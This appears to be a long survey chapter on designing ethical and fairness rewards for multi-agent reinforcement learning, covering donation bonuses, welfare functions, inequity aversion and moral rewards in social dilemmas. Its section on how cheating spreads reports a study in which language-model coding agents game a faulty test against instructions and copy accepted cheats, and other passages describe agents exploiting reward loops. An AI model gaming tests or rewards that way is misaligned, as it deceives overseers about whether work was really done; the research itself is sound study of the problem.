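The extra reward of 1 for taking an apple from the box also weakens what deters an agent from taking an apple it doesn't need and giving it back. The agent gains 1 for taking the apple and loses 1 for giving it back, which cancel out and leave only the ethical rewards. With a bonus of 0.7, each loop loses 0.3w before discounting, where w is the ethical weight, but with any bonus above 1, the agent would gain reward from the loop at every positive weight.

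### Timing income to avoid tax

Agents in a simulated economy have learned to exploit cut-offs of this kind. In *The AI Economist* (2020), agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. A planner, which also learns by reinforcement, sets their taxes to balance equality against total income. Each simulation has ten tax periods. At the end of each period, every agent pays tax on that period's income, and the revenue is divided equally among them.

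The agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income. This lowered their average tax rate under the planner's taxes and under a standard formula from economics, both of which had lower rates for some high incomes. A simplified schedule shows why it works. Suppose the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that:

| Income in two periods | Tax in two periods | Total tax |
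|---|---|---|
| **100, then 100** | 40, then 40 | 80 |
| **200, then 0** | 60, then 0 | 60 |

An agent that earns everything in one period pays 20 less on the same income. If the higher rate applied to the top part of income instead, the agent would pay less by spreading its income evenly.

The planner's taxes still worked reasonably well. Equality was 47% higher than without taxes, total income was 11% lower, and the product of the two was 16% higher than under the next best tax system. So a rule that agents can exploit may still be better than the alternatives, but a designer can find this out only by measuring the outcome as well as compliance.

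### How cheating spreads

Agents in these simulations discover such tricks through their own rewards, but agents built on language models can also copy them from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 such agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

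When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

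Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission and that it also shows other agents a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered, but most agents still copied the method. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more, especially if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

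These agents had finished training, and rewards did not change their policies. Every task was also a programming problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents that gather apples. In the gathering game, agents do not read one another's records, and equal treatment already gives each of them the same incentive to exploit a faulty bonus. But designers who use ethical rewards with language-model agents should be careful about displaying scores. If one agent earned points by passing the same apple in and out of the box, a shared scoreboard would show the others the method and that it was rewarded.

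### Checks a designer can run

A designer can detect some of these problems before training. The donation box has only two actions, so the designer can list the short loops by hand, covering cases where the agent is just below, at, or just above the threshold and the box is empty, partly full, or full. The designer then adds up the discounted rewards around each loop and compares the total with what the agent would earn by staying still.

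Optimising the penalties and the bonuses separately is also useful, because it can show whether one policy is best on both. If the policy with the highest bonus total breaks norms that another policy keeps, no such policy exists, and the guarantees behind the ethical weight do not apply. In the gathering game, an agent trained only on the bonus would have an incentive to take apples from a full box and put them back.

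After training, Mayoral Macau and colleagues counted how often agents incurred penalties and compared the agents' ethical returns with those of the reference policy. Counting penalties would detect an agent that takes apples without need, but not one that gives away so much that it ends up in need, since that breaks no norm. Comparing returns could miss both behaviours if the reference policy had learned the same loop.

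Counting apples would catch both. An agent that follows the intended rules takes at most k apples from the box and, once it holds k, never drops below k again. It therefore cannot give away more apples than it has gathered from the ground. If its recorded gifts exceed that number, it must be putting back apples it took from the box.

Designers should also measure the outcome the reward is meant to promote, for example by counting the steps each agent spends in need. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a threshold by defining reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than an ordinary *base policy* achieves. If agents trained without the ethical reward serve as the base policy, the 2023 agents pass this test, because both survived far more often with the ethical reward. But the definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the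 base policy, and there can be no such correlation if selfish agents never donate. A simple hand-written policy that donates would be a better base policy.

Testing only at the chosen ethical weight can miss loops that appear at higher weights. With a bonus of 2.34, agents would have a reason to loop at a weight of 1 but not at 0.78. Designers can train agents at several weights, including some well above the one they intend to use, and look for a point where ethical returns keep rising while agents spend longer in need. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed.

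When agents can observe one another, Vaid recommends also evaluating them where they can see other agents' graded work, since a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat readily around others. In the gathering game, a designer could add one agent programmed to take apples and give them back, let the others keep learning beside it, and check whether they still leave apples in the box for those in need.

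## Fairness as a term in the reward

A donation bonus rewards an act, and agents can sometimes perform the act without making anyone better off. A designer can instead reward how the apples end up divided. An agent then has little to gain from taking an apple out of the box and putting it back, since everyone's share is the same afterwards. But the designer needs a formula that turns a list of shares into a single number, and formulas that all sound fair can favour different outcomes.

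### Scoring a division of apples

If n agents receive shares u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the simplest measure of the outcome is the *sum of welfare*, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, which utilitarians favour. *Maximin* uses only the smallest share, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's view that a society should give priority to those who benefit least. The *Nash product* multiplies the shares together, so one very small share lowers the whole score.

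The *generalised Gini welfare function* sorts the shares from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones at least as much weight as the larger ones:

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ and the weights add up to 1

The *Gini ratio* measures only inequality. It adds up the absolute differences between agents' shares, counting every pair twice, and divides by 2n times the total of the shares, where n is the number of agents. With this formula, two agents can score at most 0.5, so the ratio of 0.6 reported earlier for selfish agents in the donation game corresponds to 0.3 here.

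These are the scores for the three divisions, with the best in each row in bold:

| | (2, 10, 12) | (6, 7, 8) | (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | **24** | 21 | 15 |
| Smallest share (maximin) | 2 | **6** | 5 |
| Nash product | 240 | **336** | 125 |
| Gini welfare with weights 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 5.8 | **6.6** | 5.0 |
| Gini ratio (lower is more equal) | 0.28 | 0.06 | **0** |

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) lists three properties that designers may want from a welfare function. It should be impartial, so that swapping two agents' shares doesn't change the score. It should be efficient, so that a division scores higher when every agent gets more. It should also be equitable, so that moving apples from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score. The sum is not equitable, because moving four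 apples from the agent with 12 to the agent with 2 leaves the total at 24. The Gini ratio is not efficient and is open to the levelling-down objection, because it ranks (5, 5, 5) first even though every agent has more in (6, 7, 8).

Designers who use an inequality measure therefore usually combine it with the total. The Gini welfare in the table already does this, because its weights make it equal to the average share multiplied by one minus the Gini ratio. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same formula becomes maximin when all the weight is on the smallest share, and ranks divisions in the same order as the sum when the weights are equal.

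*α-fairness* also connects the sum to maximin. It adds up uᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α) over the agents, or log uᵢ when α is 1. *FairDICE* (2025) uses this measure and notes that α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives the Nash product, and very large values approach maximin. In the example, (2, 10, 12) scores highest until α reaches about 0.6, after which (6, 7, 8) does. By choosing α, a designer decides how much total harvest to give up to help the poorest agent.

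Adding the same amount to every return can change how the Nash product ranks outcomes, which is a problem in games with penalties. If every agent had four more apples in each case, (2, 10, 12) would rank above (6, 7, 8), with 6 × 14 × 16 = 1,344 against 10 × 11 × 12 = 1,320. Returns in the Ethical Gathering Game are often negative, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number. A designer would have to shift all the returns upwards first, and the size of the shift could change which outcome ranks highest.

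### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for how a single person values a division, rather than a score for the whole group. Their model, called *inequity aversion*, starts from the person's own share and subtracts two charges:

Uᵢ = uᵢ − a × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − b × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Both averages include everyone else, counting zero for anyone to whom the penalty does not apply. The weight a measures dislike of having less than others, often called envy, and b measures dislike of having more, often called guilt.

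In (6, 7, 8), the agent with 6 apples is behind the others by 1 and 2, so its utility is 6 − 1.5a. If a is greater than two thirds, the agent would prefer everyone to have 5 apples. Guilt lowers the utility of the agent with the most apples, but the agent with 12 in (2, 10, 12) would prefer to have 8 in (6, 7, 8) only if b is above about 0.89.

If all three agents share the same weights, their utilities add up to 24 − 10(a + b) for (2, 10, 12), 21 − 2(a + b) for (6, 7, 8), and 15 for (5, 5, 5). The total is therefore highest for (2, 10, 12) when a + b is below 0.375, for (6, 7, 8) when it is between 0.375 and 3, and for (5, 5, 5) when it is above 3. Moderate inequity aversion favours (6, 7, 8), as maximin does, but strong inequity aversion leads to levelling down, since every agent gets less under (5, 5, 5) than under (6, 7, 8).

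Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the model to agents that learn over many steps. Comparing rewards at each step would make little sense, because two equally successful agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment. The researchers instead gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

new total = γλ × old total + latest reward

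Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls the fading. At every step, each agent receives its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which it calculates from everyone's running totals.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Even this small guilt weight can matter because the penalty recurs at every step. Suppose γλ is 0.95 (an illustrative value) and an agent is already ahead of all the others. Eating another apple adds 1 to its lead at the first step, 0.95 at the next, then 0.9025, and so on, for a total of 20 if later penalties are not discounted. At a weight of 0.05, the total guilt penalty is 1, equal to the reward for eating the apple.

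### What envy and guilt did in two games

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games where ordinary learners do badly. In Cleanup, an agent has to stop harvesting and clean a river for apples to grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples around it has a 5% chance of producing a new one at each step, a spot with one apple nearby has a 0.5% chance, and a spot with none stays empty forever. Agents in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 from their own reward and 50 from the reward of any agent it hits.

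When all five agents in Cleanup had a guilt term, which penalised being ahead of others, two of them consistently cleaned and the group's total return was high. An agent with many apples quickly learns that cleaning reduces its guilt, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help, because an envious agent can fine a neighbour that only harvests, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

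The results were reversed in Harvest. Guilt helped only slightly, while a single envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined neighbours that harvested too much. However, the group lost much of its reward to these fines.

When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion acts as an early warning, since it immediately penalises behaviour that would hurt the group only much later. This would also explain why it helped agents that were not very good at learning from distant consequences.

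A smaller test shows that envy can be destructive. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all of the richer agent's remaining apples, but it gained no apples by doing so. Ordinary learners did not press the button, but envious agents did. Guilt has a different weakness, because agents without it can exploit those that have it.

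Later results were mixed. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023) proposed a *kindness reward* that multiplies each envy or guilt comparison by an estimate of the other agent's intention. The estimate is based on a prediction of how much the other agent's action changed the surroundings, compared with the actions that agent could have taken instead. In the paper's version of Cleanup, the group's total reward averaged 757 with the kindness reward, 471 for ordinary learners and 402 with plain inequity aversion. Plain inequity aversion also scored below ordinary learning in Harvest. The paper describes the inequity-averse agents as disliking being ahead, but the weights it prints for the two games switch on envy and switch off guilt, so it is unclear whether envy or guilt did badly. It also reports only totals, which cannot show whether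 kindness made the division of rewards any fairer.

### Rewarding gains for the worst-off

Maximin is easier to turn into a reward because the designer only has to track how the worst-off agent is doing. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) uses such a reward to train agents called RAWL·E. Four agents collect berries on a grid, eat them to stay healthy, and can throw them to one another. In the *capabilities* game, only tall agents can see berries in trees and only short agents can see berries on the ground. In the *allotment* game, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more than others.

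An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. After each action, a RAWL·E agent receives 0.4 if the action raised the lowest well-being in the group. It loses 0.4 if some available action would have raised it and the agent did something else. The researchers compared these agents with ordinary learners that also earned a reward for sharing:

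| Event | Ordinary learner | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Foraging where a berry grows | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surviving to the end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dying | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Improving the worst-off agent's position | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failing to improve it when possible | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues lowered the rewards for eating and foraging so that RAWL·E agents would not receive more reward overall. An ordinary learner earns 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. A RAWL·E agent that could help the worst-off neighbour earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating the berry and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it to that neighbour. Throwing would still earn 0.3 more if eating earned the full 1.0 before the 0.4 deduction, so the incentive to share at that step doesn't depend on the lower eating reward.

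The penalty is stricter than in the general method that Woodgate and colleagues describe, where an agent is penalised only if the lowest well-being falls and so can stand by without penalty. In the experiment, an agent is penalised for standing by whenever it could help. This makes helping a duty, much as Singer thinks it is, whereas the donation bonus treats it as an optional good deed.

The researchers tested each group over 2,000 games of up to 50 steps. These are the averages:

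| | Capabilities: ordinary | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: ordinary | Allotment: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Gini ratio of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Berries eaten by the group | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
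| Length of game in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent gained most, with well-being about a third higher in the capabilities game and half higher in the allotment game. Greater equality did not reduce total well-being. There was no statistically significant difference in how much the worst-off agent or the whole group ate, and Woodgate and colleagues class the effect on the length of games as negligible. RAWL·E agents therefore seem mainly to have increased the worst-off agent's reserve.

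RAWL·E agents shared more often than ordinary learners in the allotment game. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it, and RAWL·E agents used norms of throwing berries 42 times on average, compared with 26 for ordinary learners. Some of their norms were also more general, such as throwing a berry whenever one's own health is high.

At least some of the published settings cannot be the ones that produced the results, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce from the paper alone. In the published settings, agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so none could starve within 50 steps. But the average capabilities game lasted about 40 steps, and a game ends early only when every agent has died.

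The maximin term does not reward one of the loops that a bonus for giving allows. Under the bonus, two equally healthy agents could throw a single berry back and forth and earn 0.5 for every throw, but they would never earn the maximin term's extra 0.4, because the lower of their two positions would not change. However, the maximin term also fails to reward a single gift to one of two agents who are tied for worst off. Suppose the shares are (2, 2, 12) and the rich agent gives one apple to one of the others, making them (3, 2, 11). The smallest share is still 2, so the gift earns nothing. Keeping the apple brings no penalty either, because no single gift could have raised the minimum. The Nash product would reward the gift, because it rises from 48 to 66.

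The experiment does not compare maximin with the Nash product or any other fairness rule. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers in the field generally test an ethical method against a baseline with no ethics. The results are good evidence that rewarding a higher minimum can help the worst-off, but they don't show that maximin is the best formula for doing so.

### Fair shares and total output

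Two 2026 studies compare objectives, both in Cleanup. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents to maximise either the sum of everyone's returns or the sum of their logarithms. The sum of logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product, and it gives an extra apple more weight when the agent receiving it has few. An extra apple raises the score by log(3/2) = 0.41 for an agent with 2 apples and by log(13/12) = 0.08 for an agent with 12. Training with the logarithmic objective means dividing each agent's expected gain from an action by that agent's expected return.

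The logarithms produced a more equal division than the sum, as one would expect, but they also produced more apples. By the end of training, the group collected about 120 apples per game with the logarithms and about 40 with the sum. Under the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini ratio was near 0.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples cannot easily tell which rewards came from its own actions.

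When using logarithms, they also varied how much weight each agent gave the others' returns. Weighting those returns at 70% of the agent's own led to the most apples. The fully cooperative version, which weighted all returns equally, did worst.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found the sum much more productive but no fairer. They trained five agents, and in the most productive group each agent's reward included the average outcome of the others. The group collected 1,530 apples per game. But the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The researchers also calculated Nash welfare, a version of the Nash product scaled so that it equals the average return when all returns are equal. It was only 70 for this group, although the average return was about 300. (It would have been zero, but their formula adds 1 to every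 return before multiplying.)

The fairest group used inequity aversion. Each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Nash welfare was 270, the same as the average return. The total return was about 12% below that of the most productive group, but the smallest share was much larger.

The two studies differ on how well the sum works. Training may explain some of the difference, since Xu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps with games of 100 steps, and Mohamed and colleagues for 5 million steps with games of 1,000. The poor harvest in the shorter experiment may therefore mean that agents learn slowly from the sum. But longer training did not remove the inequality, because a group that splits into cleaners and eaters can have a very high sum.

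### Equality of what, and among whom

All these formulas take a list of shares, but the designer has to decide what to put in the list. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who cooperates, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Comparing only their prison terms would make the betrayer look like the victim. Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's outcome against its own best and worst possible outcomes. On that scale, the betrayer scores 1 and the partner 0.

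The same problem appeared in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received large envy penalties and stopped moving. With a different fairness term, which penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average deviates from a target, the low earners singled out high earners and fired at them. Rescaling the rewards, together with two other changes, led both kinds of agent to cooperate more.

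Rescaling would be a mistake in the Ethical Gathering Game, though. In practice, Demir and colleagues take an agent's highest running total so far as its best outcome. An agent that has never held more than two apples would get a full score with two, the same score as a neighbour with its usual twenty. The donation norm exists because agents have unequal ability, and rescaling would hide the resulting need. Rescaling is better suited to judging whether agents behaved cooperatively than whether they have enough.

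Designers also have to decide whether a fairness measure should count gifts. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) measures fairness by individual rewards only, and notes that earlier researchers also counted gifts between agents. In a game about donation, a measure that left out gifts would miss the improvement the designer wanted.

The designer also has to decide whose shares to compare. Kumar and Yeoh allow the list to contain groups instead of individuals, which is practical when people keep entering and leaving a system. But a group's average can hide how little one member has. If the agents with 2 and 12 apples form one group and the agent with 10 forms another, the group averages are 7 and 10.

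### Over what period, and who can see it

Fairness at every moment differs from fairness over a whole game. Xu and colleagues criticise many reward terms for measuring fairness only at the current moment, and Kumar and Yeoh let designers use either the total an agent has received so far or its average per step. A fair division can depend on what happened earlier, and an ordinary reward based on the current state and action may not be able to capture that.

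When rewards depend on chance, fairness can be measured by expected or actual shares. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents gets 10 apples and which gets none. Each agent expects 5, so the smallest expected share is 5, but the smallest actual share is always 0. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that designers should apply the welfare function to expected returns, which would count the coin toss as perfectly fair. That is reasonable if the agents play many times and their luck evens out. If they play once and need a few apples to survive, a designer should care about the actual shares.

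Repeated play does not guarantee that turns will even out. Mohamed and colleagues also tested Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever in game after game. The researchers then gave agents a running record of everyone's estimated returns across games, which made further gains worth less to agents that had been ahead. This spread the penalties among the agents, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

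Finally, a fairness term requires information about each agent's share. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's running total, and RAWL·E agents observe everyone's well-being. Outside a simulation, agents with different owners would rarely have such information. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own rewards and apply the same predictions to what it saw others do. If an agent earns 1 for an apple, it estimates that its neighbour does too. In the version that produced the equal division in Cleanup, agents also estimated how much the other agent would earn later, so a cleaner about to harvest was no longer treated as poor.

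Agents sometimes did better with these estimates than with the actual rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that saw one another's actual rewards produced less than those that estimated them, and their poorest agent received less than half as much as the poorest agent in the estimating group. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, agents that saw the actual rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return ended at −1,935. The estimating agents kept harvesting, but the researchers had also selected a weaker envy penalty for them, which may explain part of the difference.

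When agents could see only the area around them, the part of the method that estimated others' future earnings relied on views of unfamiliar places. Inequity-averse agents then reacted to earnings gaps that did not exist, and cooperation among them collapsed. Removing this estimator restored only some of the cooperation.

In the Ethical Gathering Game, an agent cannot see how many apples its neighbour has. If the designer calculated a fairness reward from everyone's apples and gave each agent only the result, a gift would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, in situations that looked identical to the agent. The agent could learn how much giving helps on average, but not when its neighbour needs an apple.

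## Rewarding rules or results when other agents are selfish

A fairness term rewards a result, such as a larger share for the worst-off agent, so computing it requires measuring every agent's outcome. The penalty and bonus in the Ethical Gathering Game reward following a rule, which requires little more than the agent's own action and the state it acted in. Both kinds of reward can teach an agent to cooperate, but a selfish neighbour may then exploit that cooperation. The donation-box experiments never tested ethical agents alongside selfish ones, so the evidence for this comes from simpler games.

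### Moral theories as rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote five moral rewards for repeated two-player games. If u is the agent's own payoff in a round and v is its opponent's, the rewards are:

- **Utilitarian:** u + v
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
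- **Virtue-equality:** 1 − |u − v| / (u + v)
- **Virtue-kindness:** 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0
- **Virtue-mixed:** half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward, with kindness scaled down to 1

The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on results, while the deontological and kindness rewards depend on rules. Each replaces the game's payoff instead of adding to it, which amounts to dropping R₀ from the combined reward R₀ + w·Rₑ. These agents therefore have no separate selfish reward to trade off against the moral one.

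The 2023 paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and its victim 1. One round then brings an agent the following rewards, worked out from the formulas:

| | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Utilitarian** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
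| **Deontological, after the opponent cooperated** | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **Deontological, after the opponent defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Virtue-equality** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Virtue-kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Virtue-mixed** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating and a kind agent gains 5, whatever the opponent does. An equality agent does best by matching its opponent, so it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Against a defector, the deontological agent earns 0 whatever it does.

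### What selfish learners did to them

Tennant and colleagues paired every type with every other and with a selfish learner. They ran each pairing 100 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. All agents used Q-learning and observed only the previous round's moves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner always ended up defecting. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with every opponent. A selfish opponent exploited them in every run, earning 4 per round while they earned 1.

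The equality agent protected itself by defecting against selfish opponents, which left both with a payoff of 2. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half their runs, and an equality agent exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. With more rounds of training, it slowly learned to cooperate. Adding kindness to the equality agent's reward removed its protection against selfish opponents. Under the reward formulas, a mixed agent gains from defecting against a defector only if equality makes up more than 62.5% of its reward, and the tested version used 50%.

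Suppose two owners each care about their own agent's payoff in the game, and each installs either a selfish or a utilitarian reward. Two selfish agents earn 2 each, and two utilitarian agents earn 3 each. If the rewards differ, the selfish agent earns 4 and the utilitarian agent earns 1. Each owner does better by installing the selfish reward, whatever the other installs, so the choice of rewards is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game.

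The deontological agent's defeat is harder to interpret, because nothing in its reward favours cooperating with a defector. In the paper's set-up, its estimates for the two actions start at zero and stay there whenever the opponent has just defected. The program must then break a tie, and the reported result implies that it chose cooperation. This explanation is an inference from the published rules. If ties had gone the other way, the agent would have played tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Against tit-for-tat, with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a selfish agent earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 by always cooperating and 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 by always defecting. The same moral reward could therefore produce either an agent that is easy to exploit or one worth cooperating with, though no experiment shows that a selfish learner would have learned to cooperate.

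Adding back some self-interest would break the tie. If the agent received the game's payoff as well as the penalty, it would earn 2 for defecting against a defector and 1 for cooperating, so it would retaliate in that round without violating its rule.

Selfish agents cooperated more in the other two games, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2. In the Stag Hunt, players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

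| Runs that ended in mutual cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent with an equality agent** | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| **Selfish agent with any other moral type** | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |

Incentives alone don't explain these figures. When its partner always cooperates, a selfish agent should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 4. In the Stag Hunt it should always cooperate, because cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. It did neither reliably. The likely reason is that both agents acted at random when training began, and against a random opponent cooperating and defecting both average exactly 3 in each of these games. A selfish agent could therefore come to favour either action before its partner became predictable. Longer training might well have made selfish agents worse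 partners in the Volunteer's Dilemma and better ones in the Stag Hunt.

### Choosing partners in a mixed population

Real agents may be able to avoid neighbours that exploit them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let 16 agents choose their partners. The agents were of nine types: selfish, four of the moral types above, and four antisocial types with opposite rewards, such as an aggressive agent that earns 5 for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Leibo and colleagues' payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

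Utilitarian and kind majorities worked best, with about 70% of agents cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority, cooperation settled at 60%. The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but they had learned to choose defectors as partners.

This odd result follows from the reward. A deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against an agent that cooperated last time, and it loses nothing by defecting against a defector. The agents in this study acted at random 5% of the time, so even a perfectly trained one would defect by accident in 2.5% of its games. It would therefore lose an average of 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner (calculated from the paper's settings) and nothing with a defector. The agent also received no game payoff, so a partner's defection did not lower its reward.

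Deontological agents earned less in the game than any other type, while aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents did especially well among them. The deontological agents were still succeeding by their own reward. They avoided the situations in which their rule applied, much as an agent might stop gathering at k apples to escape a penalty for hoarding. A designer who checked only for violations would miss the problem in both cases.

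Surrounding a selfish agent with cooperators did little to make it cooperate. With a utilitarian majority, its rate of cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. It cooperated most among equality agents, at close to 40%. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate of about 40%, but that rate alone cannot explain it, since defecting against an opponent with a fixed rate of cooperation always earns 1 more than cooperating. A better guess is that equality agents try to match their partners. If they do this by copying a partner's last move, they will defect against an agent that has just defected.

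A population of selfish learners can also escape constant defection without any moral reward. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that the outcome can depend on whether the agents learn at different speeds. The agents remain selfish and short-sighted, and only the mix of learning rates changes. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect. A rise in cooperation after adding moral agents might therefore come partly from the added variety, so a fair comparison also needs a varied selfish population.

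### The same rewards in a language model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trains Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The prompt contains a table of payoffs and the previous round's moves, and the model must pick "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never uses the words "cooperate", "defect" or "Prisoner's Dilemma", so that the model cannot reproduce a textbook answer from memory.

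The researchers used PPO to adjust about 5% of the model's parameters over 1,000 training episodes, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The model's opponent was either a tit-for-tat program or a second model in training. The reward was the game's payoff, the utilitarian sum, the deontological penalty (now 3), or the payoff and the penalty together. The model received a penalty of 6 for any answer other than the two permitted words.

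Against tit-for-tat, the rewards led to these policies:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| **Game payoff** | To defect |
| **Utilitarian** | To cooperate |
| **Deontological** | Almost never to defect after cooperation, and to prefer cooperating in general |
| **Payoff plus penalty** | To cooperate and defect about equally often, while avoiding defection after cooperation |

Every prompt included the selfish instruction to score as many points as possible. The utilitarian and deontological models learned to override it, at least in this setting.

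The selfish model learned a poor strategy for maximizing its own payoff. If its tit-for-tat opponent starts by cooperating and they play five rounds, always defecting earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, whereas always cooperating earns 15. The model probably learned to defect because training rewarded each answer separately and ignored how the opponent would respond, so its behavior reflects short-sightedness as much as selfishness.

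In another test, the researchers trained models on game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. The models became more cooperative, but less so during training than models given a moral reward from the start.

The researchers then tested the trained models in four other games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4" in the prompts. The deontological model almost never chose action4 after its opponent had chosen action3. It kept to the same rule as the deontological agents of 2023, but unlike them, it mostly chose action4 after its opponent had.

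The utilitarian model chose the first action nearly every time in every game. This was a mistake in Defective Coordination, which pays each player 4 if both choose the second action, 1 if both choose the first, and nothing otherwise. Against a random opponent, a utilitarian should choose the second action because it produces an average total of 4, compared with 1 for the first.

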